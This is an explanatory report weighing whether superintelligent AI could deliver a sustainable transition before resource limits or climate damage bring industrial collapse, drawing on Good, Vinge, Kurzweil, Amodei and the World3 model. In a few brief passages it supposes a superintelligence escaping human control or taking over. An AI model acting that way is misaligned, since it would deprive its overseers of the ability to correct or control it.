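# Could a technological singularity deliver a sustainable transition before industrial civilisation collapses?

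## What the question asks and where it came from

A technological singularity is a point after which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world too fast and too far for people to foresee. Some people who expect one hope it will solve industrial civilisation's environmental problems. Machines cleverer than any human would work out how to repair the climate and end resource scarcity, and automated factories would then do the work. Others expect environmental damage and resource shortages to bring industrial civilisation down first.

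The answer depends on when superintelligent machines might arrive and when industrial civilisation might collapse, both of which are uncertain. It also depends on whether the machines would fix anything if they arrived in time. Several of the writers who started this discussion were confident that the machines would arrive but doubted that they would help.

### The terms

A singularity is usually expected to come from artificial intelligence (AI). A superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It could produce a superintelligence, but so could steady progress over a longer time. A superintelligence that was used only to prove theorems would not amount to a singularity, because the rest of the world would go on much as before.

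Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed technology that would build large products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. It is part of the hope because a sustainable transition needs physical construction as well as intelligence, for example to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The 2014 encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity* includes a looser sense of "singularity" that covers any radical social change from new technologies such as this one. This report uses the narrower sense, which centres on superhuman minds.

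"Collapse" is the awkward term in the question, though the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined it decades ago. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives his definition as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. In a passage in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021), Tainter specifies that the loss takes no more than a few decades, and he calls anything slower or milder weakness or decline. An ecology blogger was therefore a little unfair to complain, in ConservationBytes' *What does collapse mean and should we continue using the term* (2022), that environmental writers use the phrase "societal collapse" all the time and have not tried to define it.

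Other definitions focus on people's basic needs. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, by the philosophers Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. The decline must affect most of the population and be hard to reverse. A bad government that a better one could replace does not count, because the society still has the capacity to provide these essentials. The choice of definition affects how real cases are classified. Some researchers call the loss of population at the end of the classic Maya period a collapse, while others answer that only a class of warring divine kings fell and Maya society carried on. UBC Magazine's *What is societal collapse?* also proposes testing whether a society can meet most people's basic needs, partly because hierarchies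 can disappear without leaving people worse fed.

Here collapse means a large, lasting and unplanned loss of population, production and social organisation across most of the industrial world. A recession does not count because output recovers. A gentle decline over two centuries is too slow by Tainter's timescale, and a deliberate reduction in consumption is planned. The collapse of a single low-lying island state would be a catastrophe for its people, but it would be too local to count.

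Collapse is also different from extinction. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, defines the two separately. It also gives separate names to the risk of losing 10% of the world's population and the risk of losing 25%, in each case within years or decades and along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The paper acknowledges that these thresholds are partly arbitrary, with 10% marking a loss that has precedents and 25% one that does not. Even a 25% loss today would leave about six billion people alive. The distinction matters to this question because extinction would permanently rule out a singularity, whereas collapse might only delay it, for a length of time nobody can estimate.

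### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The hope rests on an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the idea of machines surpassing people to Turing in 1951, and the intelligence explosion to a text by Good from 1959. The version usually quoted comes from Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

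An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. This argument depends on each improvement not making the next one too much harder to find, which the definition does not guarantee.

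People who quote Good usually leave out two passages that the filmmaker Barrat includes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The first is the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The second is a condition attached to the "last invention" line, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat reads the opening sentence as a response to the arms race, war and pollution. Pollution seems to be Barrat's addition, since the quotations from Good don't mention it, and Good himself later connected the sentence with the Cold War. By 1998 Good had changed his mind, writing in a biographical note for an award that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover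 by the machines.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to take on the hardest problems of science and to bring major medical advances every month. He also expected that curing disease would cause overpopulation and that cheap robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would need to give political and economic advice to offset these effects. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 his estimate was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. An editor of the 1962 volume objected in a note that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The general point still holds, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

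Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave Good's argument a name and a date. By his own account in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he had been promoting the idea since a magazine column of January 1983. The idea spread through his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not coin the term, since the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge's singularity depended on superhuman intelligence. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, people would get a glut of technical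 riches and never properly absorb them.

Vinge's essay gives very little reason to expect a rescue, and it doesn't mention climate or pollution. He was almost sure that superhuman machines would arrive, but unsure whether people would like the result. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

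### The warning about limits

The opposing worry took its modern form in 1972. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials, had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study where growth was leading, and the team built a computer model linking population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, most probably resulting in a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". They also concluded that people could still change those trends. The book has sold more than ten million copies in 28 languages, according to Dartmouth Library.

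The idea of overshoot, using resources or emitting pollution beyond what the Earth can sustain, comes from this line of work. (In climate policy the same word means temporarily exceeding a temperature limit.) A society can live in overshoot for a while by drawing down its groundwater, forests and soils. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, describes how overshoot becomes collapse when problems accumulate until they overwhelm people's productive capacity, ingenuity and attention. Before that point, a society can still recover through a sustainable transition, a change to an economy that can continue without using up resources or destabilising the climate and ecosystems. The 1972 team also wanted their stable world to meet everyone's basic material needs, which rules out achieving stability by leaving most people poor.

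Meadows and colleagues had also met a general form of the singularity hope, long before anyone attached it to AI. They reported that technological optimism was "the most common and the most dangerous reaction to our findings". Their example was whalers, who had answered each shortage with more power and better equipment and had wiped out one species after another. They saw a choice between accepting a limit and continuing to grow in the hope of another technological leap when the next limit arrived. A superintelligence is about the largest such leap anyone has proposed. Meadows and colleagues wanted society to ask of any new technology which limit a growing system would meet next if the technology worked perfectly, and that question also applies to technologies invented by a machine.

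### How the two became a race

For some decades the two literatures had little to do with each other. Vinge brought them closer in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, about what would happen if his prediction failed. In the slides, he still called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future" (Vinge, 2007). He was ranking it as the most likely of the futures that avoid catastrophe, not claiming that it would avert the catastrophe.

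In the failure Vinge imagined, programmers never learn to use the growing power of their hardware. Large software projects fail, demand for better chips disappears, and research on materials stagnates. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do general-purpose nanotechnological assemblers, which Vinge thought would depend on something like AI for their greatest success. He pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity went, and called this period the Age of Failed Dreams. Environmental and resource threats would remain, as would nuclear weapons, and he thought a return to nuclear confrontation "stoked by environmental stress" was a very plausible way for civilisation to end. He also sketched happier versions, including a long golden age with a smaller population, but found repeated cycles of disaster and recovery more believable.

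The Long Now Foundation hosted Vinge's 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, and published a summary that describes the environmental stress as something "that a Singularity might have cured". The slides don't make this claim, and they list the size of the environmental threat among the things nobody knows. So the clearest statement of this idea in the record of that evening may come from the foundation rather than Vinge.

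In *Race for the Future*, Mike Treder (2011), a former managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explicitly described a race between emerging technologies, better governance, and breakdown in the world economy and the global ecosystem. Treder thought breakdown was far ahead. Bad governance was contributing directly, by failing to cut emissions or stop overfishing, and indirectly, by underfunding research and so slowing technologies that might help. Even with major breakthroughs in AI and nanotechnology and much better government, Treder did not expect to avoid serious harm, because population pressure and the inertia of the climate might still be too much. Treder saw the realistic choice as one between a bad century and a far worse one. One reader objected in the comments that an "AI genie" might appear and rearrange the whole planet, but called this unlikely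 and "nothing to plan on".

In *Does Evolution lead to Singularity?* (2015), the engineer Marco Alpini broadened "singularity" to mean any point at which change becomes so fast that people lose control. He counted five approaching together: one caused by AI, an evolutionary one as people redesign their own bodies and minds, an ecological one, a carbon one as cheap oil runs short, and an economic one. He argued that the five are linked and can set each other off, and that only a civilisation wise enough to handle its own technology will get through. Much of the article's material on oil and renewable energy is out of date, but the framing is still useful because it counters the assumption that technology and breakdown are opposing sides in a race.

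### The timing condition

The hope has a minimum requirement that simple arithmetic can express. Let *A* be the number of years until superintelligence, *B* the further years it takes to design remedies and build them at scale, *R* the years the Earth takes to respond, and *C* the years until collapse. Then the rescue comes in time only if

*A* + *B* + *R* < *C*

A forecast that superintelligence will come before collapse establishes only that *A* is less than *C*, not that the remedy will work in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is 10 years away and collapse is 35 years away. If building the remedy takes 10 years and the Earth's response takes another 20, the remedy takes effect after 40 years, five years too late.

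Neither of the middle terms looks negligible. The sustainable scenario in *Beyond the Limits* assumes that new technologies take 20 years to develop, and in the same model, delaying the whole programme of technical and social changes by 20 years made collapse unavoidable. As for the Earth, Steel and colleagues report that phasing out fossil fuels would noticeably reduce heating within two decades, compared with high emissions. They rightly present this as good news, but the planet would still be warming, only more slowly.

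A superintelligence might shrink *B* a lot. How much depends partly on whether the transition to superintelligence takes years, which Vinge called a soft takeoff in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), or happens much faster, in a hard takeoff. *R* is harder to shorten because greater intelligence does not make oceans, ice and forests respond sooner. Shortening it requires a remedy that acts faster.

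The inequality is somewhat too strict because the stages can overlap. People can build clean power stations now, and less capable AI can help with design before any superintelligence exists. *R* also needs to cover only the time until the danger of collapse recedes, which may be shorter than the time to full recovery. But the inequality is also too generous, because it treats the four numbers as independent. Wars and shortages on the way to collapse could delay the research and the chip factories, increasing *A* as *C* runs out.

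Even if the remedies arrive in time, somebody still has to use them for a sustainable transition. Good's proviso that the machine be docile and Treder's worry about governance are both relevant here, because a superintelligence might escape control or obey owners who have other plans for it.

The attempt must also not bring collapse nearer. Building AI takes energy and materials, and the promise of it can weaken present efforts to cut emissions, an effect climate researchers call mitigation deterrence. Meadows and colleagues anticipated this when they warned that faith in technology could divert attention from the underlying problem. *C* must therefore take into account how people act on that hope. If they put off cutting emissions because they expect a superintelligence to do it for them, and the delay brings collapse ten years closer, a superintelligence that would have arrived five years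 before collapse will arrive five years after it.

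## The case for counting on superintelligence

People who look to AI for a way out of environmental trouble rarely write the whole argument down. Put together from their essays, talks and interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries have cut emissions too slowly to avoid serious damage, and are unlikely to speed up enough.
2. The main obstacles are missing knowledge and high costs.
3. Intelligence, working through science and engineering, overcomes obstacles of that kind.
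4. AI will soon supply far more intelligence than human researchers can.

If all four claims hold, advanced AI looks like the best way to avoid collapse, and perhaps the only one. The weak version of this conclusion is that people should develop AI while also cutting emissions. The strong version is that they should accept higher emissions now for the sake of AI, because AI will more than make up for them.

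### Slow cuts

In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank that he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep to its climate goals. Schmidt replied that it would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Business Insider also quotes his view that AI's energy needs would far exceed any gains from conservation. He did expect firms to become more efficient to avoid large power bills, according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*.

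Schmidt's explanation fits badly with the rest of the argument. If countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, the main obstacle is political, and it's not obvious why a more intelligent machine would remove it. The best reply is that cheap enough technology needs less organising, because people will buy a cheaper power station without a treaty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grants that social factors hold back climate action, but expects AI-assisted research to make it so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections lose their force.

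### Climate as an engineering problem

The fullest argument that knowledge and cost are the main obstacles is Jason Crawford's *We should install a thermostat on the Earth*, a chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, published by The Roots of Progress. Crawford wants people to control the climate as they control the temperature of a room, and he thinks "stopping climate change" is the wrong goal.

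He thinks this is feasible because the imbalances are small compared with the natural flows. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates nearly all of it back to space, leaving about 300 terawatts to warm the planet. In the first decade of this century, about 760 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide entered the air each year. Human activity directly produced 33 billion tonnes of that, and only 14 billion tonnes stayed in the air. A change of a few per cent in one of these flows could cancel the imbalance, though a few per cent is still an enormous quantity of material.

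Crawford proposes three controls: clean energy to reduce emissions, carbon removal, and sunlight reflection. Capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air with machines now costs $250–600 a tonne, so removing all human emissions this way would cost $10–20 trillion a year. He has more hope for grinding up olivine, a mineral that binds carbon dioxide as it weathers, at perhaps $10 a tonne. That estimate covers little more than the energy and machinery for milling, so an actual industry might cost much more.

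Carbon removal is also slow. Crawford calculates that even if people removed 10 billion tonnes a year more than they emitted, lowering the amount in the atmosphere by 10% would take over 30 years. He therefore also wants to reflect sunlight by releasing sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, because this would act within years. It would shorten *R*, the time the Earth takes to respond in the timing condition.

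Crawford estimates that offsetting all the excess heating from past human carbon dioxide would cost $634 million a year, which looks too low. At the $0.35 a kilogram he assumes, that buys about 1.8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released 15–20 million tonnes and cooled the world by about 0.5°C. Annual releases would cool the world more than a single eruption of the same size, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. But even at ten times the price, the scheme would cost far less than the trillions of dollars in yearly damage he expects from unmitigated warming.

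Crawford explicitly leaves open who would set the thermostat, how fast to build the system and how much to spend on it. He doesn't regard climate change as an existential threat. In the more optimistic models he cites, 4°C of warming reduces world output in 2100 by 1–8%, and in the more pessimistic ones by 10–23%.

Crawford's plan relies on technology in general, with no special role for AI, so it fits poorly with the view that superintelligence is the only way out. If he is right, human engineers could do much of the work with drills, mills and balloons.

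### What more intelligence would buy

Amodei's essay has only a short passage on climate. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes the core of it, his hope for "atmospheric carbon removal and clean energy technology" along with lab-grown meat. He is much more specific about biology, where he expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a description he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He has worked in biology, and the tenfold speed-up he expects there doesn't automatically carry over to power stations.

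Amodei's discussion of what intelligence can't do is more useful here. He wants people to discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence", which AI for Less Suffering quotes from the essay, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

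All five apply to the climate. A pilot plant has to run for years before anyone knows how long its parts last. Fertilising the ocean to grow carbon-absorbing plankton may have side effects that only trials at sea would reveal. Ecosystems are hard to predict even with good data, and two United Nations resolutions hinder ocean fertilisation.

According to The Roots of Progress, the best current processes for direct air capture use 1,600–4,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the theoretical minimum is about 180. A superintelligence could therefore cut the energy use by a factor of between 9 and 24 at most. That would make carbon removal much cheaper, but removing 33 billion tonnes a year would still take at least 0.7 terawatts, over 3% of the world's present energy use, and the machines and power supply would still have to be built.

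Amodei expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked" and then to find ways around many of the bottlenecks, though never around physical laws. For him, the key question is how fast this happens. Some commenters in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought him far too cautious. They pointed out that AI could devote far more intellectual labour to a problem than civilisation has ever devoted to one, and doubted that anyone could confidently rule out a way around the bottlenecks. Human-like robots alone might speed up experiments tenfold, and nanotechnology might do much more.

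One commenter expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat the top human experts in 2027 and people then moved as fast as possible. That would be over a million times the sunlight reaching the Earth, so nearly all of it would have to be produced and used in space. An economy growing like that could easily afford to repair the climate, but the comment doesn't address whether it would leave the biosphere alone.

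Amodei has since become more worried about the people who would use such power. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

### Kurzweil's exponentials

The expectation that machine intelligence will soon be abundant owes much to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress is exponential, because each generation of tools helps people build the next. In a 2006 essay in Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He predicted that nanotechnology would let people make almost any product on demand,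 that hunger and poverty would end, and that "pollution will vanish".

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter on Kurzweil with the same title as Amodei's essay, reports his prediction that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, which he calls the singularity. Some of his earlier forecasts were strikingly successful. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and this happened in 1997. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower.

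His forecasts about computing have been more accurate than those about the physical world. In 2006 he expected the effects of nanotechnology to be "widespread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s. At the end of 2026, chipmakers work at very small scales, but nobody can build large products molecule by molecule, which was the ability that was supposed to abolish scarcity and pollution.

Solar power is a better test because Kurzweil gave both a growth rate and a date. In 2008 he said that solar energy use was doubling every two years and would therefore grow a thousandfold in 20 years, enough to meet all of the world's energy needs by 2028.

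He was right that solar power would become cheap and grow exponentially. Prices have fallen 90% since 2010, according to The Roots of Progress, but generation has doubled only about every three years since 2014. The difference sounds minor, yet over 20 years a two-year doubling time gives growth of about a thousandfold and a three-year doubling time gives about a hundredfold. Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of total energy use, so solar supplied somewhere near 1.4% of the total. To reach 100% by 2028 it would have had to double every eight months from then on. If it keeps doubling every three years and demand stays flat, it gets there in the early 2040s. (This slightly understates solar's contribution, because a unit of electricity often replaces more than one unit of fuel.)

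The forecast looks likely to be off by about 15 years, which could matter a great deal if the transition has to come before collapse. Crawford credits the fall in solar prices to better manufacturing processes and economies of scale. Solar power is good evidence that clean technology can become cheap quickly, but it became cheap without superintelligence.

### What AI has contributed so far

Jacobin cites hopes for particular inventions from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (a "perfect battery"), the investor Reid Hoffman (fusion power) and the computer scientist Andrew Ng (better science for sunlight reflection). The results from 2025 and 2026 are more modest.

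In January 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI model MatterGen could propose new inorganic materials with properties chosen in advance. Their collaborators made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The researchers had asked for a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and the sample measured 169, which is quite close for a material designed from a specification. Making this sample is still a long way from making a better battery, which has to survive thousands of charging cycles and be cheap to make.

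The geothermal company Zanskar announced in December 2025 that it had used AI to find a hidden geothermal field in Nevada, with no hot springs on the surface. It had not yet built a power station there. Google DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2025 on simulating and controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor that was still under construction.

Some benefits need hardly any construction. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), the investor Andrew Beebe cites a 2024 Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. The aim was to avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat. Contrails last for hours, so changing a flight plan has an effect almost immediately, whereas a new material or a geothermal field first needs years of testing, financing and building.

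These results support the claim that AI can speed up discovery. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly it could bring about a sustainable transition, because most of the work after a discovery is physical. They also don't refute the hope that a superintelligence could deliver the transition in time, since none of these systems is a superintelligence or controls a workforce of robots.

### Betting on AI, or just using it

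Most people who make this case hold the weak version or something vaguer. Sam Altman of OpenAI has listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that abundant intelligence and energy would make possible (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, explained on Heatmap's podcast *Shift Key* why he thinks AI is already a net benefit for the climate. Both claims are compatible with continuing to cut emissions.

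In a September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no question" that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time. But he also said the world had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and advised anyone wanting a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Jacobin recounts that when Huang was asked, in effect, how this would work, he mentioned solar, fission, fusion and hydro power without choosing among them. He was predicting higher emissions more than recommending them, but his advice included no plan for limiting them. He was firmer about safety, telling AI companies not to release models they can't control, according to *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026).

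Only Schmidt clearly takes the strong version. Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI. Huang also has a financial interest, since he sells the chips. These interests are a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but they don't refute it.

Schmidt's argument has a gap even if he is right that the world will miss its climate goals. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so a world that has missed 1.5°C could still end up at 2°C or 3°C, depending on how much more it emits. It is also unclear whether AI needs those further emissions. If companies can run their data centres on clean power at a somewhat higher price, constraining emissions delays AI only a little, and the choice Schmidt describes mostly disappears.

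Where there is a trade-off, the extra emissions have to bring a working remedy forward by more than they bring collapse forward. If the remedy never comes, the world is left with the higher emissions. The weak version is much safer because its emissions cuts are still worth having if AI achieves less than hoped.

Both versions also assume that whoever controls the AI will choose to use it to help the environment. Jacobin notes that carbon removal is a public good that makes nobody any money, so a company with a superintelligence might find more profitable work for it. The scientist James Lovelock's unusual answer to this worry was that intelligent machines would also need a cool planet.

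The weak version can still turn into the strong one in practice if the prospect of a future remedy weakens efforts to cut emissions, an effect known as mitigation deterrence. Crawford rejects this kind of objection to sunlight reflection, comparing it to opposing seat belts because they might make drivers careless. He says that would be a bad argument even if they did. The comparison is fair for a remedy that people already have, but Schmidt's bet accepts more risk now in the expectation of one that they don't yet have.

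## The case that resource limits come first

Schmidt's bet depends on industrial society staying rich enough to build the machines and then whatever the machines design. Writers on resource limits doubt that it will, because they expect the rising cost of obtaining energy and materials, and of coping with pollution, to use up the investment that a rescue would need. Decline might begin before superintelligence arrives, or it might begin afterwards and leave too little capital to build the remedy. In the timing condition, *C* would be short and *B* long.

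The most detailed version of this view is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. It contains no AI, but it includes a scenario in which technology improves quickly in every area.

### How World3 works

The modelling method came from Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Jackson (2016), people there had mostly used it to study why companies succeed or fail. World3 applies it to five global quantities: population, industrial capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each starts at its estimated value for 1900, and the computer calculates how they change one another up to 2100.

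Two feedbacks produce growth. More people have more children, who later have children too, and more factories produce more output, part of which people invest in building more factories. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the first chapter of the 1972 book, compares this growth to compound interest. Two other feedbacks slow growth, because people die and machines wear out. Industrial capital therefore grows only while investment adds machines faster than they wear out.

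The remaining quantities connect these loops. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser, but it also uses up resources and causes pollution, which reduces harvests and eventually shortens lives. The most important link is the cost of extraction. Once miners have taken the richest deposits, they need more capital for each further tonne, leaving less for anything else.

In the "standard run", where people carry on much as they did before 1970, this link causes the collapse. Extraction takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace the equipment that wears out, and industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals also decline because they depend on industrial products. Population keeps rising for a while, since the next generation of parents has already been born, and then falls as food and health care run short. The 1972 book includes computers among the industrial products that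 other sectors have come to depend on, so anyone still trying to build a superintelligence at that stage would have trouble getting the parts.

Growth towards a limit need not end badly if people see the limit coming and respond at once. In *A Synopsis*, a summary of their 2004 update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows attribute overshoot to rapid growth towards a limit combined with a delay in noticing or responding. The 1972 book illustrates such a delay with the pesticide DDT. The team calculated that if farmers began cutting its use in 1970 and stopped completely by 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not fall back to its 1970 level until 1995.

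Having more resources helps less than one might expect. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a steady rate *g*, the stock lasts only *T* years:

*T* = ln(1 + *gs*) / *g*

The standard run starts in 1970 with enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year, they would last 60 years. Doubling the stock would add 16 years, for a total of 76.

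In reality, consumption would slow as prices rose. Meadows (1972) allowed for this in a separate model of chromium, in which buyers use less of the metal and switch to others as it becomes expensive. Even so, doubling the reserves extends the period of affordable use only from 125 to 145 years. In World3, doubling all resources leads to a different collapse, because industry grows for longer and produces more pollution than the environment can absorb.

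The team compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without predicting where or when it will land. They did not offer these runs as dated forecasts. World3 has no countries or wars, and it combines all nonrenewable resources into one stock. Leaving out wars makes the model too optimistic. Using a single stock is also optimistic in one way, because any mineral or fuel can replace any other, but it means the model cannot properly represent a switch from finite fuels to sunlight.

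### The high-technology scenario

The sixth of the ten scenarios in the 2004 update comes closest to the singularity hope. It adds a full set of technologies but doesn't change how many children or goods people want. The world starts with twice the standard stock of resources. From 2002, technology reduces pollution and resource use per unit of output, and raises crop yields, each by up to 4% a year. Farmers also protect their soil from erosion. Wolfram's *Scenario_6*, the documentation for a software version of the model, gives these rates and a 20-year delay for developing the technology.

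Without the delay, a 4% annual improvement would have halved pollution per unit of output by about 2019. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) reports that pollution emissions with the delay are only 10% below their 2000 level in 2020 and 48% below it in 2040. Herrington, who tested the model against data, considers even this highly optimistic by historical standards.

The outcome depends on which technologies are combined. With pollution control, better yields and soil protection, but no improvement in resource efficiency, the economy declines abruptly after 2070. Adding resource efficiency prevents the collapse, at least this century. In 2100 the world has a stable population of just under eight billion, little pollution and roughly the same level of human welfare as in 2000.

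But living standards eventually fall. Meadows and colleagues report that industrial output starts to decline around 2040, because protecting people from hunger, pollution, erosion and shortages takes more and more of the available capital. Eventually technology, social services and new investment all become too expensive at once.

Wolfram's page also extends the run to 2500. In that extension, the population settles at around ten billion, everyone is very poor, and life expectancy is 27.6 years. This is weak evidence because the run applies relationships estimated from the twentieth century to a society unlike any in the data.

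This scenario is more encouraging than its reputation suggests, because fast but ordinary technical progress avoids collapse for a century without any superintelligence. A superintelligence that only produced better designs could shorten the 20-year delay and raise the 4% rate, but people would still have to pay to build everything. If it also made construction far cheaper, perhaps with robots that build more robots, the shortage of capital that causes the decline might never happen. World3 can't show which outcome is more likely, because its equations include nothing like a robot workforce.

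The scenario that does last adds social change to the technology. From 2002, couples want two children on average and society aims for a fixed, modest level of industrial output per person. Nearly eight billion people then live well while their burden on the environment declines. Meadows and colleagues think technology alone is unlikely to do this, because people use it to pursue the goals they already have. If they want growth and short-term profit, better technology will help them deplete resources faster. The same argument applies to a superintelligence that obeys its owners.

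In the model, delaying action can prevent a lasting stable state. The Limits to Growth (1972) compared a world that adopts stabilising policies in 1975 with one that adopts the same policies in 2000. During the 25-year delay, the slower world uses about as many resources as the other uses in 125 years, and its stable state no longer lasts. This is a warning against leaving the problem for AI, but it doesn't establish a deadline. By assuming more resources and better technology, the 2004 update found a sustainable path starting in 2002, although 2000 had been too late in the 1972 comparison.

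### How well the model fits the data

Between 2008 and 2014, Graham Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with real data several times and found that the standard run fitted best. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) instead adjusted the model to fit data from 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, they found that society had invested more in pollution control, food production and services than the scenario with doubled resources implied. They did not use the adjusted model to project the future.

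Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data available in 2019. She used ten variables, including population, food per person and pollution. For each, she measured the model's error in the latest value, its error in the recent rate of change, and its average error over the period. A scenario counted as a closest fit if it beat or tied with the others and stayed within set margins of error, which she relaxed slightly for industrial output. The results for two variables were inconclusive.

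| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| High technology | Decline from rising costs, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

In the two leading scenarios, high technology and doubled resources, growth stops within about a decade of the study, but they differ in whether collapse follows. Herrington accepts that the data cannot yet distinguish between them, because they barely diverge before 2020. The resource data also cannot distinguish business as usual from doubled resources, because she expressed resources as a share of what existed in 1900, and on that scale the two scenarios have the same curve.

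Her table of errors also shows that food per person was rising in the real world at the end of the data but falling in all four scenarios. The ecological footprint, a measure of the land needed to support human consumption, grew between three and ten times as fast in the scenarios as in reality. The overall levels were still fairly close, but a model can match decades of growth without correctly predicting when decline will begin.

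Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, changed the model's settings to fit eight data series, most of them covering the past 50 years. Their program varied 35 parameters one at a time, kept the change that most reduced the overall error, then repeated this. The final version's error was 18% lower than that of the business-as-usual scenario. In it, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

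This is the most alarming result in the World3 literature, but there are good reasons to doubt the date. The improved settings include a labour force equal to 102% of the working-age population. The largest change raises the lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to about 15, but the default in Wolfram's version of the model is already 14, so the starting value of 2 looks odd. The fit also got worse for food and human welfare.

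The resource data are a more serious problem. Nebel and colleagues used changes in fossil fuel consumption, which show how quickly people are burning fuel, but not how much is left. When they started the program with the standard stock of resources, it settled on slightly less, and when they started with twice as much, it settled on a figure between the two starting values, with a slightly better fit. The data can't determine when the stock will run out if they can't determine its size. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are still rising.

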